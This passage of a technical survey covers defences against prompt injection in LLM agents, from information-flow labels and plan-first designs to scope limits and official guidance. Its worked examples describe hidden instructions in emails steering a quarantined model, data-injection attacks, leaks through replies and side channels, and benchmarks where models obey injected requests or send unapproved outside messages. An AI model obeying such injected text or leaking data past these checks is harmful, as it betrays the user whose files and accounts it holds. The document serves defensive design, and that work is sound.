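Suppose the user tells the mail assistant to send the file that Anna, the user's architect, asks for in her last email. Anna wants the floor plan, but an intruder in her email account has hidden an instruction in the message to choose the user's tax return instead.

The harness applies a policy built from the two above: the decision to send and the recipient must be trusted, and the recipient must be entitled to read the attachment. The assistant then takes these steps:

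1. The planner looks up Anna's address in the user's contacts and requests her last email.
2. The harness stores the body of the email in a variable, so the planner's context window stays trusted.
3. The planner asks a quarantined model which file Anna wants. The hidden instruction misleads that model, and it returns the name of the tax return, which the harness stores in another variable.
4. The planner requests the file with that name. The policy allows this because opening a file changes nothing and sends nothing out. The harness puts the contents in a third variable.
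5. The planner calls the email tool with Anna's address and the file. The harness stops the call.

| Value | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Anna's address, from the user's contacts | Trusted | The user and Anna |
| The body of Anna's email | Untrusted | The user and Anna |
| The file name taken from that email | Untrusted | The user and Anna |
| The tax return, as fetched | Untrusted | The user |

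The tax return becomes untrusted because text from an email determined which file the harness fetched. Its permitted readers are those who may read both the email and the original file, which leaves only the user. Anna is not a permitted reader, so the call fails even though the intruder completely misled the quarantined model. If he had supplied a new address in the email, the call would have failed because that address was untrusted.

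The legitimate version of the request may fail too. The assistant can send Anna the floor plan only if she is already allowed to read it, and people usually ask for files they cannot open yet. If the floor plan is private, it has the same labels as the tax return when the assistant tries to send it. A check based on these labels cannot distinguish the two files, so the harness has to refuse both or ask the user.

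### Origins in a browser

Trail of Bits proposes a simpler rule for agents in web browsers. The harness keeps a list of the origins, roughly the websites, of every page and attachment in the conversation. If the list is empty, the agent may contact any site. If it has one origin, the agent may contact only that site, and if it has several, the agent may contact none. One condition covers all three cases:

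$$O \subseteq \{d\}$$

$O$ is the set of origins in the conversation and $d$ is the site the agent is trying to contact. The condition $O \subseteq \{d\}$ holds if the conversation has no origins or if its only origin is $d$. It always fails with two or more origins, because nobody can determine which site's text influenced the request.

The rule would have stopped the attacks in which a malicious page sent the agent to collect data from the user's other accounts. It would also stop a lot of ordinary browsing. An agent that compared prices at two shops could not then buy from either, and an agent that read a restaurant's menu could not look up the address on a separate map site. Each attached file counts as its own origin, so an agent given two files could not look anything up.

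Web search is harder still. Trail of Bits recommends treating it as a source with several origins and allowing it only when the list is empty. Taken literally, this rule lets an agent search and summarise the search results but not open any of them.

The rule also does not stop attacks within a single site, such as the one on Instagram. Trail of Bits notes that an attacker could use Instagram's own chat to send the data out, and the rule allows requests to Instagram.

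Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term direction that needs more research, and reports no tests of it. In the meantime, it suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser session without the user's logins. The agent then cannot read or change anything in the user's accounts unless she logs in again for it, which makes the agent much less useful.

### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent with no defence. They succeeded 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off and never with them on. They also never succeeded against an ordinary agent with the same labels and checks but no hidden variables. The researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful attacks. Hiding data therefore mainly affected how many tasks the agent could still complete.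 The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and checks only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent with the same policy checks. But with the four areas weighted equally, the undefended agent completed 84% of its tasks and FIDES completed 50%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o because it used the variables more effectively. With o1 and no policy checks, FIDES was only 6.3% behind the ordinary agent.

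In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object to comparisons with an undefended agent. They point out that agents in real products usually have to ask for approval before a consequential action, and that the undefended agent's score ignores these requests. They propose counting the tasks an agent completes without any approvals.

Their own agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES. It tells the planner the labels and policies, so the planner can look for steps that will pass. It can also ask the user to declare a piece of untrusted data trustworthy once, instead of approving each action that depends on it. The table gives their AgentDojo results with GPT-5. The ordinary agent must ask the user before every consequential action, while the others ask only when a call fails the policy check.

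| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Labels and checks only | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed about as many tasks with no approvals as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. This is the best evidence so far that strict checks don't have to make an agent much less useful. Fewer prompts should also make users more attentive to each one, since tired testers often approved dangerous commands. However, the experiment had no real users, and the researchers assumed that people would approve every legitimate action and stop every attack. A person who skims an email and declares it trustworthy removes the protection against anything hidden in it.

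Prudentia is expensive to run. On GPT-4o, an average banking task cost about 3.9 cents with Prudentia and about 0.4 cents with labels and checks only, though Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost.

They also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for browser agents. Injections diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website, and never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. But the user's tasks in WASP are to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never has to read the untrusted text.

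### CaMeL's successors

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) independently reran CaMeL with newer models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, both with and without its policies. When there was no attack, turning the policies on reduced the share of tasks completed from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. These percentages are rough because there are only 16 tasks, each run three times. But another system, TypeGuard, had a similar loss on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, falling from 15 of 21 completed to 8. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

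Across both models, only 5 of the 622 attack runs that finished succeeded even without policies, and none of 588 succeeded with them. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that the plan would never call. For example, if the user asked for a summary of recent transactions, a plan written in advance contains no payment for an attacker to redirect.

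*SPA* (2026), which extends plan-first control to agents that keep state between requests, shows the same pattern across all of AgentDojo. In its best-performing setup, 4 attacks (about 0.4%) succeeded without label checks. With the checks on, none succeeded in 949 runs, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks stopped about 53% of attempts before they ran, typically because the plan passed a tool's untrusted output to a more sensitive tool, as with Anna's floor plan.

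Garby and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost tasks. While writing its plan, their agent, Randori, can allow a particular piece of untrusted data to be used in a sensitive action. It decides this before reading any untrusted data, so that data cannot influence the decision. Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attack runs across three models. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as instructed in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

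These results depend on AgentDojo's stock attacks. *APPA* (2026) omits the benchmark because frontier models resist those attacks without any defence, so zero successful attacks there would be little evidence that a new system's checks work. On the paper's newer benchmarks, control versions of APPA and FIDES completed 90.0% to 92.5% of tasks but let through 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks.

APPA's own contribution is to help an agent recover after a blocked call, by suggesting a remedy or continuing the work in a separate branch. On a set of long office tasks, an agent completed only 35.0% without the suggested remedies and 56.5% without the branches. No attacks succeeded in either case.

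*Sightline* (2026) deals with labels that spread too far. The standard rule makes a result untrusted even if its only untrusted input made no difference. Sightline estimates which inputs affected a tool call and keeps only their labels. On AgentDojo, with the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9%. No attack got past an integrity policy in the test. But an agent that uses Sightline gives up the guarantee to complete more work, because a miss drops a label that should have stayed.

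### What can still go wrong when the checks work

These systems control which actions an agent takes and where data goes, but they do not ensure that the data is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. The harness then sends it to the right person, which the policy allows. A stricter policy could require trusted content as well as a trusted recipient, but the assistant could then never send a summary of an outsider's email.

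False values can do more harm than a bad summary because other steps may act on them. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) examines attacks that contain no commands. The attacker's text imitates the boundaries between fields in a record, so the model mistakes the attacker's value for a genuine one. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against agents running GPT-5.2.

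| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with its normal data tracking | 23.1% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% |

Separating the two models halved the attack success rate, but the quarantined model still extracted wrong values, and normal tracking added little protection. Strict tracking, which also follows data that influences which steps run, stopped every attack in the test. The researchers had extended the policies for this test to cover the agent's final answer, and they warn that writing complete policies is much harder in real settings.

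Policy checks can overlook data leaks in the model's final answer. FIDES, as tested, checks policies just before tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless. In EchoLeak, however, private data leaked through a reply, without a call to an email tool. Costa and colleagues say developers can move the check to cover replies in systems where replies matter.

Information can also leak without being copied. FIDES guarantees that private data will not flow directly to someone who should not have it, but this guarantee does not cover what an outsider can infer from the order of tool calls, how long they take or the size of network messages. Preventing every such inference would require forbidding most useful work once the agent had read anything private.

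Small permitted leaks can add up. If the assistant may tell the surveyor only whether a quote fits the budget, one answer reveals little. But if he sends ten revised quotes, each in the middle of the remaining range, he can narrow the budget to about a thousandth of the original range.

CaMeL tracks how private data affects which steps run, but Garby and colleagues show how a program can exploit a gap in this tracking to leak private data. Suppose a program sets a flag to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an account balance is high. CaMeL marks the flag as private when the program changes it. If the balance is low, the flag stays "no" and CaMeL leaves it public, even though it now reveals that the balance is low.

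They also found that CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary loop that retries failed plans, and nothing tracks data in that loop. Private data can affect whether the policy blocks an attempt, so each retry may reveal another bit of information about that data. Randori instead revises its plan using simulated tools until the plan works, and only then runs it on real data.

Mistakes like these led Garby and colleagues to write their interpreter in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program. They proved that no program the interpreter runs can use data in ways its labels forbid, except where the program explicitly declares untrusted data trustworthy. Even then, the secrecy labels hold. The proof, like most of its kind, does not cover what an outsider learns from whether a program finishes.

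The proof assumes that the labels and policies are correct, but they are easy to get wrong. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but developers don't know which attacks they will face. They also used an email's sender and recipients to infer who could read it, although someone may have shared it more widely. FIDES and Prudentia also assume that user messages and tool descriptions are trustworthy. If an attacker's text gets into either, the harness labels it as trusted and every later check lets it through.

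## What if the untrusted content is supposed to direct the work?

Plan-first agents prevent untrusted content from determining their actions, but sometimes the user wants it to. She may tell an agent to follow a recipe from a website, fix the bug described in a public report or carry out the requests in her manager's email. All three are untrusted content, yet the agent can't do the work without taking direction from them.

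The rule "never obey data" is therefore wrong for these requests. It also fails for skills, files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *Skill-Inject* (2026) points out that a skill file is supposed to contain instructions, so a defence has to find the bad ones. Some instructions in the paper's tests are legitimate in one context and harmful in another.

### Authority within a scope

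*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats such requests as delegation. Its rule, instruction integrity, requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. If the user says "follow this recipe", the recipe's steps carry her authority, but only within the scope she delegated. The recipe can set the oven temperature and add lentils to the shopping list, but it cannot make the agent email her contacts.

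Other requests make it harder to tell how much the user has delegated, and the rule does not define the limit. Suppose she tells the mail assistant to do what the surveyor asks in his email, and he asks for a date to visit, a copy of the floor plan and a deposit. She surely meant to include the date and may have meant to include the floor plan, but she may not have expected the deposit.

Qu and colleagues also distinguish two ways that untrusted text can do harm. In attribution confusion, the agent mistakes something in the data for a command from its user. In judgement manipulation, the data contains no command, but it sways a decision that the agent has to base on it. To rule out the second, they require that

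$$J(q,\, d \oplus \delta) = J(q,\, d)$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $d$ is the data, $J$ is the agent's decision, and $\oplus$ means adding the text $\delta$ to the data. The rule covers only additions that are irrelevant to the task, which are those that would not change a correct reasoner's answer. For example, an agent that reviews scientific papers should give a paper the same score after its author adds a sentence calling it the best work in the field.

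### A slanted product page

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three dehumidifiers and buy the best one under £200, and one seller has slanted its page. The seller could do this in several ways:

| What the seller adds | What could go wrong | Rule that forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden command to buy this model | The agent takes the command for the user's | Instruction integrity |
| A step that adds a paid warranty | The agent exceeds what the user delegated | Instruction integrity, if the scope excludes extras |
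| Praise with no evidence behind it | The agent's judgement shifts | The equation above |
| A false figure for water removed per day | The agent reasons correctly from a lie | Neither |

A system like CaMeL could fix the plan in advance: read three pages, choose a model and buy it. The seller's page could not then add a purchase, but it could still influence which model the agent chooses, because the plan allows the agent to buy any of the three. According to Qu and colleagues, CaMeL provides full instruction integrity but no protection for judgement.

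The equation is hard to apply even to praise. "The experts' favourite" is probably irrelevant, but "first in an independent laboratory test" is good evidence if it is true. Deciding which sentences count as $\delta$ is a large part of comparing the products. An agent that always bought the first model on the list would also satisfy the equation, so the rule needs a separate test of accuracy.

The rule doesn't cover the false figure because the figure is relevant. A careful person with only the seller's page would be misled too. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing injection defences, found the same limit in question answering. When the attacker's goal matches the task, the attack can be plain disinformation, which contains no instructions for a defence to detect. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that search the web and write reports, cites tests in which existing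 filters caught none of the attacks that relied on the meaning of the text.

Qu and colleagues argue for a position but report no measurements. They accept that judgement is the least protected of the properties they discuss, because the agent cannot be isolated from the evidence it has to judge.

### The same action, allowed and forbidden

Siu and colleagues, whose graph of permitted flows shows which users may receive which data, argue that no action is an attack in itself. Deleting a file is legitimate if the user asked for a clean-up, but it is an attack if the instruction came from a web page. Their definitions therefore refer to an execution context, which includes the user's request, the steps so far, the agent's memory and the list of authenticated sources.

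Many earlier definitions count any instruction in outside data as an injection, which would include "bake at 350°F" in a recipe. Siu and colleagues require two failures at once:

$$s \notin S_{\text{auth}} \quad \text{and} \quad H_a = 0$$

The first part means that the instruction's source $s$ is not authenticated. $H_a$ is 1 if the action serves the user's objective and 0 if it does not. Baking at 350°F serves the objective of cooking dinner, so $H_a$ is 1. An instruction to email customer data has an unauthenticated source and does not serve the user's objective. Under these definitions, a defence has to identify which input caused the action, where that input came from and what the user wanted. A filter that sees only the text cannot determine what the user wanted.

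One of their own examples exposes a gap in their combined formula. A user asks for ingredients, and the recipe's website contains text telling the agent to pay with a particular card. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the card, even though the purchase serves her objective. But the formula accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the objective, and it separately requires every action to do so. The source test therefore never rejects anything by itself, and the card payment passes. To reject it, the formula would need a record of which decisions the user delegated. She let the recipe determine the ingredients but not the card. Neither paper explains how to compute this delegated scope.

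The slanted page is also a problem for this framework. The biased purchase passes if $H_a$ only tests whether the agent bought a dehumidifier under £200. To test whether the agent bought the best one, the checker has to repeat the comparison from the same pages. Siu and colleagues concede that a model judging $H_a$ may be unreliable under attack.

### Fixing the scope before reading

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can determine a task's scope reliably enough for ordinary code to enforce it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* lists the ways existing systems set permissions for a task: a model writes them, fixed rules generate them, or the user configures or approves them.

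One approach is to set the scope from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. If a model writes the scope, it may make mistakes, but the untrusted text cannot cause them because the model has not read it yet. Code then keeps the agent within that scope, however persuasive the text is.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from two sceptics, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026). They gave an email assistant requests that authorised it only to read and summarise emails. The emails asked for a reply, and some falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to send one. An assistant running on Llama 3.3 70B replied to about half of them. Meta SecAlign, the version of that model trained to resist injections, replied to more than 85%. The system prompt allowed replies in some circumstances, which may have contributed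 to both models' errors. But a harness that withheld the tool for sending email whenever the user asked for a summary would have prevented all of these replies.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested the idea on requests that leave more to outside content. They sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups:

- The user states the action and all its details, such as a new address.
- The user states the action, but a file or message supplies details, as when she asks the agent to pay a bill.
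- The user leaves the action open, as when she asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the stock attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases in the open group, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two. An injection in a to-do list can look like another item, and filters did badly on open requests once the attacker could adapt. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded 54.2% of the time in the open group and 17.3% when the user had stated everything.

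Three systems that restrict actions held every group to 11% or less. Progent and DRIFT derive permitted tools or steps from the user's request. ROPE, which comes from an overlapping group of researchers, accepts a sensitive value only if it traces back to the user. However, on many open requests Progent and DRIFT permitted only read-only tools. If the agent cannot make payments, an attacker cannot trigger one by adding it to a to-do list, but the agent also cannot make the payments the user wants. DRIFT completed 18 to 25 percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent on two of the models. Progent and ROPE lost at most 7 points, but that figure is an average and could hide a larger loss on the few tasks where outside content determines the action.

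### Policies written by models

If a model writes the scope, its ordinary mistakes matter. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) asked a model to turn 372 access requirements into executable policies, and it got fewer than one in six completely right. Usually it produced no policy, which is safe if the system refuses by default. Errors in finished policies are more worrying. The paper also tested a pipeline that broke the work into structured steps. Among the requirements for which both methods produced a policy, eight needed rules forbidding something. The model wrote complete rules for three of these, and the pipeline did so for seven.

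Past behaviour can also leave the scope uncertain. In *Generation, Not Selection* (2026), a model inferred access rules from logs of earlier decisions. In one run it recovered eight of nine rules exactly. It missed the ninth because a broader rule fitted the same 54 approvals equally well, so even a more capable model could not have determined the correct rule from the log. The broader rule let through a request that should have been refused.

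Training looks more promising for narrow tasks. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trained a model to use only the authority each task needs. On kinds of task it had not been trained on, the model behaved safely in all 1,020 test runs, while the original model, given the same instructions, did so in 689. This result came from the best of three training runs, and the researchers suspect their tasks lacked variety.

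Other systems let a model draft the policy and have something else check it. In *ActGov* (2026), a solver (a program that searches for counterexamples) must confirm that a draft respects certain fixed rules, such as a ban on network requests prompted by injected content. The solver can prove that a policy never breaks those rules, but not that its permissions match what the user meant. *Environment Steering* (2026) reports checking its model's policies by hand and still warns that some may be too strict and others too loose. *ToolGuardian* (2026) concludes from its tests that models can be useful evaluators inside a structured process but are less convincing as the sole authority.

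### Scopes that depend on what the agent finds

In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) object that the right scope often does not exist when the user makes a request. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the channels named in a message from Bob. The narrowest safe permission covers one person and those channels, but nobody can write it until the agent has read Bob's message.

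A fixed rule can be both too strict and too loose. Suppose payments may go only to recipients the user has named. If she asks the agent to pay an emailed bill, the rule blocks the payment because the account details come from the bill and not from her. If she asks it to pay Joe back for some flowers, a web page can inflate the price because the rule checks only the recipient.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work such rules prevent. Each of its 60 tasks requires the agent to revise its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying.

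| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% | 11.7% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

The completion figures are for runs without an attack. CaMeL's zeros are expected from its design, since its plan cannot change after the agent reads something. The test is harsh in one respect, because Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which removes the obvious way to extend a scope. Meta SecAlign completed 55.0% of the tasks and let through 9.0% of attacks, the best compromise in the test. But these were stock attacks, and the adaptive search in *The Attacker Moves Second* nearly always succeeded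 against the same model.

Xiang and colleagues propose letting the plan and permissions change during the work. A model would approve each change, but it would see only a structured description of the change, not the raw email or web page. The user would settle real ambiguities, such as which emails count as urgent. Xiang and colleagues criticise Progent for passing unrestricted outside text to the model that updates its policy, and DRIFT for relying on models that an adaptive attacker might mislead. The *AutoDojo* results give some support to the criticism of DRIFT. Adaptive attacks more than doubled the attack success rate against it on all three main models, though the rate never exceeded 9.0%.

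They have not tested their proposal. It would make the approving model harder to manipulate, but a structured request to add the new colleague to the finance channel looks the same whether Bob or an intruder wrote that line.

### Claims the agent cannot check

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build their main argument on cases like that. An email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay if the approval is real and refuse if an attacker invented it. If the agent can't verify anything and sees the same text in both cases, it pays with the same probability $p$ in each. It then wrongly pays the false claim with probability $p$ and wrongly refuses the true one with probability $1-p$, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A stricter policy reduces wrong payments only by increasing wrong refusals by the same amount, whether a model or ordinary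 code applies it.

The argument depends on the agent being unable to tell the cases apart. A signed approval or a call to the head of department would let it do so, and the researchers acknowledge that their theorem does not show that indistinguishable pairs always exist. They expect these pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision. That seems likely for claims that can't be checked against a record, such as an email saying that an important client has been waiting since Monday.

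Another experiment tested how well current models infer a scope when nobody is attacking. In each of 300 scenarios, a user delegated one kind of action, and a later message requested something outside it. Without any history of earlier requests, the models carried out the extra request about a third of the time. After seeing examples of legitimate requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 7.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 still did so about 24% of the time. The history helps the models infer what the user meant, but an attacker who can shape the early requests could use it to widen the scope.

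In another test, a colleague's email asked for an internal job that the assistant could do and a message to an outsider that nobody had approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message 6% of the time, GPT-5.4 34% and GPT-5.2 65%. When the user added that external messages needed her approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

This result supports declared scopes more than the paper's title suggests. One sentence from the user removed most of the violations, and a harness could enforce that sentence on GPT-5.2 as well by checking the recipient's address. But the user has to think of the sentence before she knows what instructions the email will contain. When Yan let people write such rules in advance, they usually chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was already working.

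## What should a designer do?

A user can't foresee every email her assistant will read, so its designer has to set most of the limits in advance. Government agencies, standards bodies and AI companies have published advice on how to do this, and most of it fits into one procedure:

1. List every input that a stranger can write.
2. List every private source, and every way for the assistant to send data out or change something.
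3. Find the combinations that would let a stranger do damage, and remove one element of each or put a check in front of it.
4. Enforce the remaining limits in ordinary code.
5. Test the result with adaptive attacks.
6. Keep logs and plan how to recover.

A team that skips the first two steps will not know which limits to write or test.

### The official advice

David C of the NCSC recommends four steps to anyone who builds on a language model:

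- Awareness: developers need to know about prompt injection, and whoever owns the risk needs to accept that no product will remove it.
- Secure design: ordinary code should limit what the system can do, because an attacker who steers the model can use any tool the model can call.
- Making attacks harder: marking outside text, for example, lowers the chance that the model obeys it.
- Monitoring: attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may be the first sign of one.

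He puts more weight on secure design than on keeping malicious text away from the model, which fits the poor record of filters against adaptive attacks. His steps follow a baseline of AI security requirements from ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI also publishes the baseline as European Standard EN 304 223.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is stricter, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Australia's national cyber agency, ASD's ACSC, wrote the guidance with five agencies from allied countries, including the NCSC and CISA (CISA, 2026).

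The agencies refer designers to a checklist of threats, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026 from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. They warn that OWASP's separate list for language models may miss attacks specific to agents.

The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. NIST (2025) released a concept paper on "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. NIST has since renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, but still describes the overlays as future work. In January 2026, CAISI (2026), a centre within NIST, asked the public for advice on agent security. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarise the replies in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*. Commenters widely agreed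 that established security principles still apply but need adapting, and they wanted the government to explain how to implement them.

### What can reach the mail assistant, and what can leave it

The first two steps of the procedure produce an inventory. For the mail assistant, it might look like this:

| Part | Can a stranger write to it? | Does it hold private data? | Can it send data out or change something? |
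|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Yes, including subject lines, attachments and invitations | Yes | Yes, if the assistant can delete or move mail |
| Stored files | Yes, if the user saved them from an email or shares the folder | Yes | Yes, if other people can open the folder |
| Web fetching | Yes | No | Yes, because the address can carry data |
| Email-sending tool | Yes, if an outsider supplies its description | No | Yes |
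| Code sandbox | Yes, through the data it processes | Whatever the harness copies in | Yes, if it can reach any network |
| Memory | Yes, through notes about emails | Yes | Yes, into later sessions |
| Answers shown to the user | Yes, once the model has read a stranger's text | Often | Yes, if the display loads outside images |

The last row is easy to miss because an answer is not a tool call, but in EchoLeak the data left through the answer. Email to colleagues belongs in the inventory too, even though it sends no data outside the company. Beurer-Kellner et al. point out that an attacker could use an injected message to ask a colleague to ignore an alert or approve something dangerous.

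The inventory also goes out of date. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a read-only tool connection may gain write access after an update. This matters for tools connected through MCP, where an outside server supplies the list of actions. OpenAI advises keeping new actions off until whoever is responsible for the connection has reviewed them, and testing tools both individually and in combination.

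OpenAI's guide has three useful terms for judging an inventory. The reachable surface is everything the agent can read, do or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible once the controls apply. The maximum completed effect is the most serious thing the agent can finish before it needs an independent decision. For the mail assistant with no controls, that could be emailing any of the user's files to any address. A designer can use this worst case to decide which limits to build first.

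### Privileges after reading a stranger's text

David C quotes a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. If $A_u$ is the set of actions the user may take, and $A_1$ to $A_k$ are the sets for the people whose text the model has read, then the model may take only the actions in

$$A = A_u \cap A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_k$$

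Suppose a user's assistant reads an email from a surveyor. The surveyor can't open the user's files or send mail from her account, so the designer should prevent the assistant from doing either once it has read his email. The assistant can still tell the user what the email says.

The rule needs no labels on individual pieces of data, so a small team can apply it. But private data can still leak if the designer thinks only about actions. Anyone may fetch a public web page, so that tool stays on after the assistant reads the stranger's email. If the budget was already in the context window, the email could get the assistant to send it out as part of a web address. The designer has to keep private data out of the window before a stranger's text arrives, or block every channel that could send it out afterwards.

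### Is two out of three safe?

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent to have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

"Agents Rule of Two", published by Meta, recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties within a session: (A) it processes untrusted input, (B) it can access sensitive systems or private data, and (C) it can change state or communicate externally. The rule builds on Simon Willison's lethal trifecta, but C covers harmful changes such as deletion as well as external communication. An agent that needs all three properties must start a new session with a fresh context window or work under supervision, such as human approval.

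Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. Without A, it reads mail only from trusted senders, which would exclude a new surveyor. Without B, it has no private data and might run in a test environment, which is of little use to someone who wants help with her inbox. Without C, it sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. This last version suits the assistant best.

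An agent can also change its configuration during a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate with outsiders before it opens internal files. This works for a research task that ends with a report to the user, but not for the surveyor request, which ends with a message to an outsider.

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost, describes a diagram that labels every overlap of two properties "Safe". In its own text, Meta claims only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and says it does not replace least privilege or other defences.

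An agent can still cause harm if it lacks one of three capabilities, which are reading untrusted content, accessing private data and communicating externally. An agent that reads untrusted content and communicates externally can send spam even if it has no private data. An agent that reads untrusted content and has private data can still give its user a false answer. An agent that reads only messages from trusted senders is exposed if an intruder takes over one of their accounts.

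Memory creates a larger gap, because the rule counts properties within a single session. A poisoned note can carry an attack into a later session, and neither session appears to have all three properties unless the designer counts the note as an untrustworthy input. The harness therefore has to record the source of each note and treat the later session as having property A.

### Six narrower designs

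Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models. They describe six designs that each give up some flexibility for stronger protection.

| Pattern | How it works | Suitable task | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed set of actions and never reads the results | Directing a shop's customer to her last order or the password page | Trigger the wrong permitted action |
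| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Emailing today's schedule to the user's boss | Change the text of the email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which a later step combines with the others | Finding this month's invoices among many files | Make one file count as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing untrusted text, and another reads that text but has no tools | Drafting a reply to an email | Corrupt the draft |
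| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Telling regular collaborators about a holiday | Influence values such as the list of recipients |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's request before the model writes its final answer | Quoting car prices to customers who might try to talk the model into a discount | Influence the database query that the model writes first |

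A designer has to check what the tools in a fixed plan can do together, because fixing the plan does not necessarily make it safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

Plan-first designs seem likely to lose little usefulness in a narrow product such as an email and calendar assistant, because outside data should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. They lose more on open-ended requests, as shown by CaMeL, a plan-first design that completed none of the AgentDyn tasks.

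### The surveyor request, redesigned

A designer could combine these ideas into a small feature for checking quotes:

1. The user chooses the surveyor from her contacts, and the harness makes his address the only permitted recipient.
2. A model with no tools reads his email and returns the price. Ordinary code rejects anything other than a single number.
3. Ordinary code takes the budget figure from a place the user has chosen and compares the two numbers.
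4. The harness puts the result into a short reply that the user has already worded, then sends it.

No model receives both the email and the budget. This matters because a quarantined model can still put any private data it receives into its output, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn. A hidden instruction in the email can change only the price. At worst, one person now gets a wrong yes or no, whereas before, any file could be lost.

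Repeated answers could still reveal the budget, so the harness should limit how many it sends the surveyor. The assistant also becomes less useful, because it cannot consult the price list on the surveyor's website and the user has to specify whether the surveyor's quote includes tax.

For requests that don't fit a form like this, the assistant can prepare a draft and let the user send it. The approval screen should show the recipient and any attachments, since a user who checks only the wording could miss the budget file.

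### Limits for code and credentials

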